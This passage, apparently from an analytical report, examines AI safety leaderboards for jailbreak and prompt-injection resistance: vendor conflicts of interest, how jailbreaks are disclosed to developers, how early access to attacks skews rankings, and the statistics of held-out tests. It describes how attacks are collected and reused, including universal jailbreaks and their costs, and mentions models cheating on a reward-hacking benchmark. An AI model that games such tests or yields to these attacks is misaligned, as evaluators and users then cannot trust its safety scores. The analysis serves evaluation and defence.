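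To estimate the effect of ageing attacks, the vendor could test successive models from a developer that received neither half. If the attack success rate fell only from 20% to 17%, ageing would probably account for little of the first developer's improvement. This control is imperfect because the second developer would be training against its own attacks. The vendor should therefore also pay people to write new attacks on both the old and the new model, giving them the same time for each.

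The main practical difficulty is the number of attacks required. A few hundred would be enough to distinguish rates of 1% and 8%, but the best models now have rates well below 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.2% and 0.6%, the vendor would need about 3,900 independent attacks in each half. The whole Agent Red Teaming benchmark had 4,700, many of them related.

A researcher with an attack set could run a smaller version of this test without a developer's cooperation. They would take two copies of an open-weight model, train one on half of the attacks and the other on the same amount of ordinary safety data, and test both on the remaining attacks. Comparing their scores would show how well this kind of training carries over to new attacks, although a frontier developer with more data and better methods might get a different result.

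## Conflicts of interest among vendors, sponsors and ranked labs

A vendor such as Gray Swan is well placed to run the split-half experiment on frontier models, because it has the attacks and works with the developers. But it also has a conflict of interest, because a large generalisation gap would embarrass its customers by making their scores look inflated, and would make its own ranking look less useful.

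A conflict of interest is an incentive that could sway a judgment people expect to be impartial. It exists whether or not anyone acts on it, so finding one doesn't prove bias. In a safety ranking, the evaluator chooses the number of attack attempts, the judge, the models to include and when to publish. A biased evaluator could favor a model without falsifying anything, because several of these choices can reverse the order of two models and still be defensible.

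### Selling to the developers being ranked

Kahn names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies whose models Gray Swan helps test before release. All three also appear in Gray Swan's public rankings. A firm that wants its customers to renew their contracts has a reason to avoid upsetting them, even if nobody pays it for a good result.

The incentive matters most when someone decides what to publish. Gray Swan says it publishes every result on its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which should stop it from quietly dropping a customer's bad score. But a developer that commissions private tests can choose which ones to cite. Suppose three honest vendors test a model whose true attack success rate is 2%, and each is equally likely to measure 1%, 2% or 3%. If the developer cites only the lowest result, the published figure will average about 1.3%.

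Developers may also influence what outside testers publish. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), evaluators of one Anthropic model could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed the text and possibly redacted parts of it. Anthropic could have good reasons to redact text, such as removing a working attack. But a tester who hopes to be invited back has little reason to contest the removal of a criticism.

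A vendor that sells training material can benefit when models rank badly, because their developers then have more reason to buy attacks and safety training. Gray Swan sells safety training to companies that build open-weight models, so it could gain from showing how easily those models break.

### Taking prize money from them

Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 contest that Gray Swan held in October 2026. The contestants had little reason to go easy on a sponsor's model, because they competed for prizes by breaking models. Gray Swan also says it tests models anonymously in its competitions, which makes favouritism harder.

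A sponsor could still gain from the design of a contest. In Gray Swan's earlier competition, attacks worked about half as often in coding scenarios as in scenarios with other tools. A developer with a strong coding agent would therefore benefit from a contest with more such scenarios. There is no public evidence that a sponsor has asked for more coding scenarios.

Sponsors have a more certain advantage if they receive the attack data, as participating developers did after the earlier competition. A ranking can therefore favour sponsors even if the vendor treats every model the same way.

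### Selling defences

F5 sells a filtering product, F5 AI Guardrails, alongside the red-teaming product behind its leaderboards. A business that believes every model is easy to break has more reason to buy a filter, so F5 gains from low scores. Its published scores don't suggest that it marks every model down, though, since the three best models in its August 2026 table for common attacks all scored above 97 out of 100.

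A seller can also alarm buyers with accurate numbers. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 worked 0.5% of the time on one try and 5.5% of the time within 15 tries. A developer would rather advertise the lower figure, and a company selling filters the higher one. Dziemian's article on Gray Swan's competition is called *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. The title is accurate, since contestants broke every model at least once, but a reader might not guess from it that the best model resisted 99.5% of attempts.

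Gray Swan has reasons both to reassure and to alarm. Developers want results they can cite in a model card, while businesses are more likely to buy protection if they think models are unsafe. A vendor can satisfy both groups by reporting that the leading models are much better than the rest but that none is safe. That conclusion may well be true, so the incentive alone is no reason to reject it.

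### Ranking one's own product

On December 2, 2026, Gray Swan's tracker added a prompt-injection result for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL with "Gray Swan Cygnet", Gray Swan's own brand of protected models. Nemotron did very badly without Cygnet, so comparing the two entries also works as a before-and-after advertisement for Gray Swan.

Such a result needs extra checking. Gray Swan wrote the benchmark and holds all its attacks, so the people who built Cygnet could in principle have trained it to resist every one. Exposure would then be 100%, and the exposure formula would reduce to b, the success rate of attacks the product had been trained to resist. If those attacks worked 1% of the time and new ones 30% of the time, the table would show 1%.

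Gray Swan may well keep the benchmark away from the Cygnet team. The tracker's methodology includes an independence policy, and Gray Swan labels the Cygnet entry with its own name, so readers can see the connection. The most convincing evidence would come from another firm testing Cygnet with attacks that Gray Swan had never seen.

The same changelog records a new credit to Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark. Readers should know whether such a credit is for money, test tasks or technical help, because a developer that supplied tasks would know what they looked like, while one that supplied only money might not.

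Evaluators can favour their own products without meaning to. Neves and colleagues may have done so when they tuned the threshold of their company's GuardNet detector on the test prompts. They disclosed the tuning, so readers could discount the higher score.

### Shared directors and owners

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan and chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2025) reported that, under agreements on OpenAI's restructuring, he would sit on the board of its nonprofit and could attend all board meetings of its for-profit company as an observer. Kolter said that the committee can ask OpenAI to delay a model's release until the company has taken certain safety measures. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring, cites his court testimony that the committee has delayed releases.

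Kolter helped found Gray Swan, which tests OpenAI's models, and he also sits on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. His dual role could make Gray Swan reluctant to embarrass OpenAI and OpenAI's staff reluctant to drop Gray Swan as a supplier. His expertise is also an obvious reason to want him on the committee. Gray Swan's published results do not consistently favour OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least on the reward-hacking benchmark, but on the prompt-injection benchmark in the Claude Opus 5 system card, attacks succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5.

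An earlier conflict of interest at Gray Swan ended when an adviser, Dan Hendrycks, sold his shares. He announced the decision in July 2024, when the political arm of his nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, was backing a California bill that critics said would bring business to companies that audit AI models. Selling shares removes a person's direct financial interest, but not their friendships or their belief in the company's methods.

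A developer can also buy an evaluator. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, which makes software that companies use to red-team their AI applications. Customers can use this software to compare OpenAI's models with its rivals' models, so OpenAI now has an interest in which attacks the software includes. Promptfoo publishes much of its code, so outsiders can check those attacks for bias.

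Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025 for about $14.3 billion and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its own AI work. Scale sells training data to developers and ranks their models. It also created FORTRESS, one of the public tests in the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. Meta's stake could influence how Scale updates FORTRESS or what it builds next, though it can't change the questions Scale had already published.

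### The FrontierMath episode

The best-documented dispute over such ties concerned FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark released in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch kept most of them private so that developers couldn't train on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%.

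Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark in a new version of its paper at about the same time. Many readers learned of it only in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong said that many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. It then emerged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness.

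OpenAI's access to the problems doesn't prove that it trained on them. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score was genuine, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own test. Epoch also planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% in Epoch's test. That result doesn't settle whether OpenAI trained on the problems, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems.

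The late disclosure did harm even if the score was accurate. The mathematicians couldn't take OpenAI's role into account when deciding whether to contribute, nor could the public when the score came out. Commercial attack sets carry a similar risk. A contestant might not want to help a particular developer, and a reader might want to know that the top-ranked developer had already received thousands of related attacks.

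### Artificial Analysis and FAR.AI

Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and private benchmarking to companies, including AI developers. Its founders say nobody pays to appear in its public tables. However, it relied on partners for advice about what the Safety Index should measure, and it says the first version covers the harms that most concerned those partners.

Nvidia and Microsoft, the two main partners on the accompanying list of risks, both build models, as do some of the list's supporters, including AI21, NAVER and Reflection. Other supporters, such as CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer, sell security products. Companies with a commercial interest in the results therefore helped decide what the index would cover.

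The first version of the index doesn't test for malicious tool calls, a common result of prompt injection. This omission benefits Nvidia, because its Nemotron models resist prompt injection poorly. There is no sign that Nvidia asked for the omission, and such tests are harder to build than tests of refusals. Artificial Analysis also tests open-weight models without the safety filters that a business might add, which probably hurts Nvidia.

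FAR.AI is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who profit from its ranking, but a dramatic finding can still attract donors and support its call for a shared minimum standard for safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes FAR.AI as independent but doesn't name the ranking's funders.

FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, looking for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It estimated that an attacker could find one for as little as $24 against Grok 4.5 and for under $300 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI also said that defences already exist for every weakness it found, and that models that passed might still be vulnerable to other attacks. It would have left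 those points out if it had wanted only to alarm people.

The test by FAR.AI, a nonprofit, also provides a rough check on whether Gray Swan inflated Anthropic's or OpenAI's results. In both that test and the contest Gray Swan ran for the release of Claude Sonnet 5, Google's model did worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. This agreement is only weak evidence against inflation, because the two organisations used different attacks on different models.

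### What vendors can say in their defence

Vendors can reply that nobody else could produce comparable rankings. Gray Swan stresses that its benchmarks are proprietary and that it has a large community of red teamers. A university would struggle to match that, and a ranking by an evaluator with some conflicts may be more useful than no ranking. However, the US and British governments' AI testing bodies received all the attack data from Gray Swan's 2026 competition, so they could produce their own ranking or check Gray Swan's.

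Vendors can also argue that the need to protect their reputations keeps them honest. Suppose a developer pays a vendor $2 million a year, and publishing a bad result creates a 10% risk of losing that contract. The expected cost of publishing is $200,000. If getting caught doctoring a ranking would cost the vendor $20 million in lost business, publishing the bad result is cheaper than doctoring the ranking as long as the chance of getting caught is above 1%.

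Outsiders may have less than a 1% chance of detecting bias in a private test that they can't repeat. Developers can check some results because they receive the attacks on their own models, but they would probably complain only if their scores were unfairly bad. The threat of complaints therefore deters vendors more from underrating a developer's models than from overrating them.

Customers sometimes react to conflicts of interest. After Meta bought into Scale, OpenAI said it was ending its work with the company, and Reuters reported that Google planned to do the same. They had reason to leave, since a rival now owned nearly half of a supplier that knew about their training data. People who only read a ranking have less at stake and less information, so they are less likely to react if it is biased.

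Another defence is that customers don't always rank well. Google DeepMind uses Gray Swan's services, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro came last by a wide margin in the 2026 competition. This is good evidence that Gray Swan doesn't hide every bad result for a customer, but it doesn't rule out smaller favours, such as choosing a judge that moves a model from fifth place to fourth. A researcher could look for these by comparing developers' positions in Gray Swan's tables with their positions in tests by evaluators they don't pay. If customers consistently ranked higher in Gray Swan's tables than in the other tests, and non-customers didn't, that would suggest favouritism or greater exposure to Gray Swan's attacks.

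### The debate over lab-paid evaluators

In autumn 2026, a wider argument began over evaluators who depend on the companies they assess. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes them as auditing AI systems "on behalf of the companies that create them", and reports that policymakers, especially in California, increasingly rely on them. In September, leading developers promised some outside evaluators access similar to employees'. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's promise will produce meaningful oversight.

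OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, among them Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. OpenAI didn't have to offer any access, and an evaluator has little bargaining power when a company can decline. Safety testing in general depends on developers' willingness to cooperate, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

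Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators check specific safety claims by a developer and publish the results. It warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so it too could gain if its own evaluations made companies want more monitoring.

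Money from outside the industry can also cause distrust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much AI safety research. A critic who thinks those donors exaggerate the dangers of AI would worry that the evaluators they support do too.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is disclosure. A vendor could list beside each ranking which developers had paid it in the past year, who had received related attacks, and who had seen the results early. The list would have to be published with the ranking to avoid repeating what happened with FrontierMath, where the disclosure came too late for many of the people it affected. However, disclosure doesn't remove the incentive, and most readers can't work out how much to adjust a developer's score for its contract with the vendor.

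Some evaluators refuse money from the companies they assess. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It takes no cash from frontier developers or their executives. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI accepts free use of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others. Free use is a much weaker tie than a salary, but losing it would matter to an evaluator that ran many tests. Gray Swan would find it harder to refuse developers' money, because it would need someone else to pay for its prizes.

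Pooled funding would let developers keep paying without giving any one of them much influence over a vendor. Each would contribute to a common fund, and an independent administrator would choose who tests which model. A developer unhappy with its score could no longer punish the vendor by hiring another. Brundage has suggested both pooled funding and a rule under which those being audited "can pay but not select". But if the developers jointly controlled the fund, they might all prefer a lenient administrator.

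Brundage cites financial auditing as a warning about what can happen when auditors come to depend on their clients' money. Even so, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider outside scrutiny of financial statements more rigorous than that of AI. An Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to undergo independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. According to MINT Research, the developers commission these audits themselves, so auditors will still have an incentive to please their clients.

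A company can also separate the staff who rank models from those who sell products. The ranking team would have its own budget, and nobody in sales could see or delay its results. This protects the ranking staff from salespeople who want a better score for a customer, but the owners still profit from both businesses. The separation works better if the team publishes its test plan in advance, including the number of tries, the judge and the safeguards, so that nobody can choose those settings after seeing which model they favour.

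Public funding removes the need to please developers, but a government has interests of its own. The US testing body CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the center's independence. A government might want its own country's models to look safer than foreign ones, or want a company it is in a dispute with to look worse. Funding from several governments would reduce that risk, though they would have to agree on who runs the tests.

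For a ranking like Gray Swan's, the most practical safeguards are probably pooled prize money, a published list of who received which attacks, and a public body that reruns a random sample of the tests. The reruns would cost far less than a second Arena. They would also make a biased score more likely to be caught, and a vendor's reputation depends on whether bias is caught.

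## When attacks are disclosed, and to whom first

If a vendor gives its attacks to one developer a month before another, both developers' scores can be accurate while their order in the ranking reflects only when each received the attacks. A public body that reran the vendor's tests could confirm every score and still miss this unfair advantage. Software security has long had rules about who should learn of a flaw first, but AI developers have adopted them only in part.

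### Coordinated disclosure in software

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. The wait is usually a few months, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. When several companies' products share a flaw, a coordinator can tell them all. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988. It arranges an embargo with the affected companies and publishes an advisory once they have released their fixes. This gives the companies time to protect their users without letting any of them suppress the report.

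AI developers follow similar rules when they find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out its approach. Anthropic waits before publishing details, but may shorten the wait if the details are already public or extend it if a patch is unusually hard to deploy.

Anthropic and OpenAI are often stricter about the disclosure of jailbreaks of their own models. Both pay outsiders for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without its consent, and OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement covers all prompts and findings. Unlike an embargo, these restrictions can last indefinitely.

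### Why the practice fits AI models poorly

Models from several developers may share the same weakness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one message template from Gray Swan's 2025 contest that worked in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in 33% on each of Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A finder who told only Google would leave Cohere's and Meta's users exposed. Telling all three makes a leak more likely, and if one of them publishes first, attackers learn what to try on the others' models.

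A fix by one developer may also achieve little. Anthropic found that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code that Amazon had got from Claude Fable 5.

A jailbreak may have no complete fix, which makes it hard to say when an embargo should end. Anthropic has argued that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI doesn't expect anyone to eliminate prompt injection either.

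Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because it says fixing them takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The Rapid Response experiment partly supports them, since its best patch stopped most unseen variants. A fixed deadline would therefore suit jailbreaks better than an embargo that lasts until the flaw is gone.

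The flaw may also return with the next model. A software company normally carries repaired code into its next version, but an AI developer may have to train each new model to resist the same attacks. Someone has to try the old attacks to find out whether the training worked, which is a good reason to let developers keep them. Gray Swan says sponsors can use its contest data to measure the safeguards of their next models.

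### What developers have adopted since 2025

In March 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a disclosure system for AI. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarises its three parts: a standard report form with rules for good-faith testing, legal protection for testers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would help developers communicate about shared flaws and keep a public record of what they did to fix them.

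The report form now exists as a prototype. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a tool that turns one submission into a standard report for many developers and coordinators. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the tool could deliver reports to only a few organisations when it was released in July.

Longpre and colleagues also surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Eight coordinate with other organisations and nine allow public disclosure, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors. Only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether the finder has already made the flaw public. An evaluator would need that information too, because any developer can train on a public attack.

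HackerOne (2026) launched a "safe harbor" for good-faith AI research in January. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against such research, but only on systems they own or control. A researcher testing one jailbreak on five companies' models would need all five to adopt it to be fully covered.

The coordination centre is the furthest from completion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an arrangement for members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information about jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask for figures on how much members use it. If members use it, they may learn about attacks before non-members in the same ranking do.

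Anthropic lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a central body to notify every affected developer of all serious jailbreaks at the same time. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a stake in how they treat outside testers. But simultaneous notice would also help rankings, because no developer would get a head start.

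### How a month's notice changes a ranking

Suppose a vendor collects 1,000 attacks in March. Two developers, Alder and Birch, have equally robust models. On each model, 8% of the collected attacks work, and so do 8% of new attacks.

Alder sponsored the collection, so the vendor sends it the attacks on May 1. Within a month, Alder updates its filters so that only 1% of the 1,000 attacks still work, but the update doesn't help against new ones. Birch receives the attacks on June 1 and makes an equally good update by July 1, so the result depends on when the vendor runs the test.

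| Test date | Alder, collected attacks | Birch, collected attacks | Either model, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 15 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| June 1 | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| July 1 | 1% | 1% | 8% |

All three sets of scores are accurate. On June 1, Alder's customers are safer if criminals are using the collected attacks. But a company that signs a two-year contract with Alder because of the June ranking is relying on a difference that disappears within a month.

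The update might also partly protect against new attacks. If it cut the success rate of those attacks from 8% to 5%, Alder would have a real advantage of 3 points over Birch in June, while the ranking showed 7. Birch could gain the same 3 points by July.

Early notice helps only if the developer can act on it before the test. If Alder could respond only by training a new model, and released that model in August, both developers would score 8% in June.

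The vendor could avoid the problem by testing both models before it sends the attacks to anyone. It could also give both developers the same notice, but the test would then measure how well each developer patches known attacks in a month. That result is useful if the vendor labels it that way.

### The dates a ranking should state

Readers could judge the effect of timing if a ranking stated:

1. when people wrote or collected the attacks;
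2. when each developer received them, and which ones it received;
3. which version of the model and its filters the evaluator tested, and when the developer last changed either;
4. when the evaluator ran the test.

A score may reflect a patch for the attacks if the developer changed the model or its filters after receiving them, but not if the last change came earlier. The date of the last filter change matters because a developer can change filters without renaming the model. Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a new classifier within weeks of suspending it, so tests in early June and in July would have measured different products under the same name.

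A vendor should ask developers to confirm receipt as well as recording the delivery date, because the date doesn't prove that anyone at the company read the material. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests and received only an automated reply.

The ranking should give the publication date of any attack that is already public, since every developer could have seen it from then on. Both vendors and contestants can publish attacks. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which ended on April 6, 2025, required contestants to keep their attacks private only until 30 days after the contest, so they were free to publish from early May.

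### Gray Swan's terms in 2025 and 2026

Gray Swan published the 2025 ranking on May 9 and said that developers who co-sponsored the contest would get the full attack data. The sponsors couldn't have trained on that data before the ranking, because contestants wrote the attacks during the test. According to the contest rules, Gray Swan did not train its own defences on contestants' attacks.

Later comparisons were different because the Agent Red Teaming benchmark came from the same data, so a sponsor could already have seen all of its attacks. Keeping the leaderboard private would hide the attacks from the public but not from the sponsors.

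Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 came about six months later, and The Decoder reported that the rival models did worse. All three developers had sponsored the contest and were entitled to the data, so different access doesn't easily explain Claude's lead, although Anthropic may have made more use of the data. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic was still reporting results on this benchmark on May 28, 2026, almost 14 months after the contest ended.

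For the 2026 competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. A developer could no longer train on every attack that had succeeded against its rivals' closed models, so it had not seen part of the benchmark.

The narrower disclosure terms make later rankings more informative, but they protect users less. For example, Anthropic received the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, but OpenAI did not, even though many of those attacks also worked on OpenAI's models. Coordinated disclosure would normally require Gray Swan to tell every developer whose model the attacks could break.

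The competition's own ranking again came before the attacks were shared, but some developers already knew about the test. Dziemian and colleagues report that Anthropic proposed the competition, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI and Amazon collaborated on the design. A developer could have used this knowledge to prepare a model, although Amazon's Nova 1 Premier was one of the easiest to break in the later replay.

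Dziemian announced the data sharing on March 18, 2026, but gave no delivery dates. Anyone who reuses the benchmark on a newer model needs those dates, though they aren't necessary for the original ranking.

### Which developers went without the data

The public record doesn't give a complete list of who received the data in either year. Eight developers had models in the 2025 contest. Gray Swan named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as co-sponsors and also thanked "other labs", so it's unclear whether the other five developers (Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Mistral and xAI) received the data.

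Seven of the 22 models in the May 2025 results stayed anonymous at their developers' request. None of the 15 named models came from Google or Amazon, so both companies' models must have been among the seven. Google DeepMind was then entitled to receive attacks on every named rival, while readers couldn't see how its own models had done.

Sponsorship can also change quickly. Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors* shows that both companies joined during the 2025 contest. By November, Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) listed the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon as the Arena's general sponsors, but not Google DeepMind. A developer's past sponsorship therefore does not reliably show which attacks it has.

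Gray Swan named OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as developer partners in the 2026 competition. The test also included models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which Gray Swan didn't name as partners. Its wording allows for unnamed partners, so these five may also have been partners.

The Chinese developers' models were open-weight, so under the terms Anthropic and OpenAI received the attacks on Moonshot's Kimi K2. If the Chinese developers received no attacks, Moonshot did not get even those on its own model. Google would have missed the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest group in the benchmark.

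### Whether to publish the attacks

Publishing the attacks lets outsiders check a ranking by looking for near-copies, rerunning the attacks and seeing whether the judge made sensible decisions. Because JailbreakBench is public, for example, readers could check why the protectai-v2 detector scored zero. Publication also lets a developer that can't afford to sponsor contests get the attacks on the same day as its larger rivals.

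Publicity can also force companies to act. Longpre told Stanford HAI that software companies once didn't want to hear about security bugs either, and that "sunlight is the best disinfectant". Keeping some attacks secret may protect very little, because attackers already have the material. FAR.AI built some of its successful jailbreaks from parts that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

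The main argument for secrecy is that attacks can still work after publication. An attacker could reuse the template from the 2025 contest by inserting a different harmful request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Publication also uses up the test items, because every developer could soon have seen all of them.

When attacks are kept secret, readers have to trust the vendor's account of the attacks and the judging. The secrecy is also incomplete, since contestants know their own attacks and sponsors receive many more. Outside researchers, customers and developers without a contract are the least likely to see the full set.

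The case for secrecy seems much stronger for attacks that could help someone cause mass harm than for an attack that makes a shopping agent recommend the wrong hotel, where a short embargo followed by publication is easier to defend. Several compromises between secrecy and publication are possible.

A vendor can publish a sample of its attacks. After the 2026 competition, Gray Swan released 95 that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL but on no closed model, and considered them safe for proprietary systems. They are less safe for Qwen's users, some of whom run downloaded copies that Alibaba can't patch. Readers also can't use the sample to check how the closed models ranked, because all of those models would score near zero on it.

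A vendor can also describe its methods but withhold some attacks. With *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI published a classification of jailbreaks, its cost calculations and excerpts from real examples, but held some attacks back. Outsiders can therefore criticise the method but can't repeat the whole test.

Public institutes can check data that isn't released to the public. CAISI and its British counterpart received the full 2026 data, and CAISI says it will use them to improve its own security measurements and to advise on future contests. A published rerun of the ranking would help readers more, because they now have to trust Gray Swan.

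Another compromise is to publish the attacks when the vendor retires the test. But an attack set can become too easy for one company's models while its attacks still work on another's, as happened with Claude and Gemini on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The vendor should wait until the attacks fail on commonly used models, and warn their developers before publishing.

Before then, the vendor could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the attack file on the day it finishes collecting the attacks. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals none of the attacks but would change if even one character in the file changed. When the vendor released the file, anyone could check that it had existed on the stated date and that nobody had altered it since.

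## What held-out and private test sets restore

A vendor can stop the public from reading its attacks by keeping them secret until it retires the test. Developers can still prepare for the test to the extent that the secret attacks resemble ones they already have.

### Three kinds of unseen test

When a vendor sends developers a random half of its attacks and withholds the rest, as in the split-half experiment, the withheld half is a *held-out set*. The same people wrote both halves, in the same weeks and for the same scenarios, so preparing a model for the delivered attacks also prepares it well for the held-out ones.

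A *private test set* is any set whose text the evaluator doesn't publish. A developer may still have seen it, as is possible with Gray Swan's tracker.

An evaluator can also build a test using writers and scenarios that are new to developers. This costs the most because the evaluator can't reuse an existing collection.

The choice can change a score greatly. In the earlier example, a developer had trained on some of a vendor's attacks, and 1% of those attacks still worked, compared with 4% of new texts in familiar scenarios and 10% of attacks in new scenarios.

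| Test | What the developer may have seen | Measured attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Other attacks by the same people in the same scenarios | 4% |
| Private test set | Anything from none of the attacks to all of them | 1% to 10% |
| Test from new sources | None of the texts or scenarios | 10% |

Fomin found a real difference of this kind, of up to 8.4 points, for attack classifiers.

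### What fresh attacks can measure

If a developer has seen none of a test's attacks or close copies of them, its exposure is zero, and the measured rate is an unbiased estimate of the success rate of new attacks. One test may come out too high or too low by chance, but the average over many such tests would be right.

A held-out set measures resistance only to attacks of the same kind. One made of planted emails shows how well a model resists other planted emails by similar writers, but not how well it resists attacks through web pages or long conversations. Claude Mythos 5, for example, did well on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark but badly in Anthropic's browser tests. A larger held-out set from Gray Swan's benchmark would have made the first result more precise, but it would not have revealed the model's weakness in the browser.

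Holding attacks out also doesn't correct for how the vendor chose them. A random half of Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark would still be biased against the models that took part in the competition.

### How much chance remains

Even a test with no exposure has sampling error. Suppose an evaluator tries 1,130 attacks on a model, as many as the Gray Swan benchmark in the Claude Opus 5 system card contains, and 2% of them work. If the attacks were independent, the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, would be

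√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,130),

or about 0.4 percentage points.

But the 1,130 attacks share 28 scenarios, about 40 attacks to each. An attack is more likely to work in a scenario where others have worked, so each extra attack in the same scenario adds less information. The within-scenario correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if sharing a scenario makes no difference and 1 if all the attacks in a scenario succeed or fail together. With m attacks in each scenario, the correlation multiplies the variance by

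1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If ρ is 0.2, the variance is about 8.9 times larger and the standard error rises to about 1.2 points. The 1,130 attacks then provide only about as much information as 127 independent ones. The 0.2 is an assumption, but a vendor could calculate the real value from its own results.

A difference between two models is usually taken seriously only if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. To rank reliably below the model with a 2% attack success rate, a rival would need a rate of about 3.3% if the attacks were independent, but about 7% if they had a correlation of 0.2.

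For the published results within 15 tries, a more cautious calculation treats each of the 28 scenarios as a single observation. This gives the largest standard error that correlation within scenarios could produce.

| Compared with Claude Opus 5 (2.0%) | Success within 15 tries | Difference | Largest standard error | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.6 points | 4.0 points | No |
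| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 3.5 points | 5.1 points | Not on this calculation |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | Not on this calculation |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 18.0 points | 8.0 points | Yes |

Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol probably isn't due to a lucky choice of scenarios, but its lead over the other Claude models might be. The table tends to overstate the error in these comparisons because it treats each model's results as independent. All the models faced the same scenarios, and if one model is hard to break in a scenario, others often are too. Comparing two models scenario by scenario would usually give a smaller error, but outsiders can't do this without each scenario's results.

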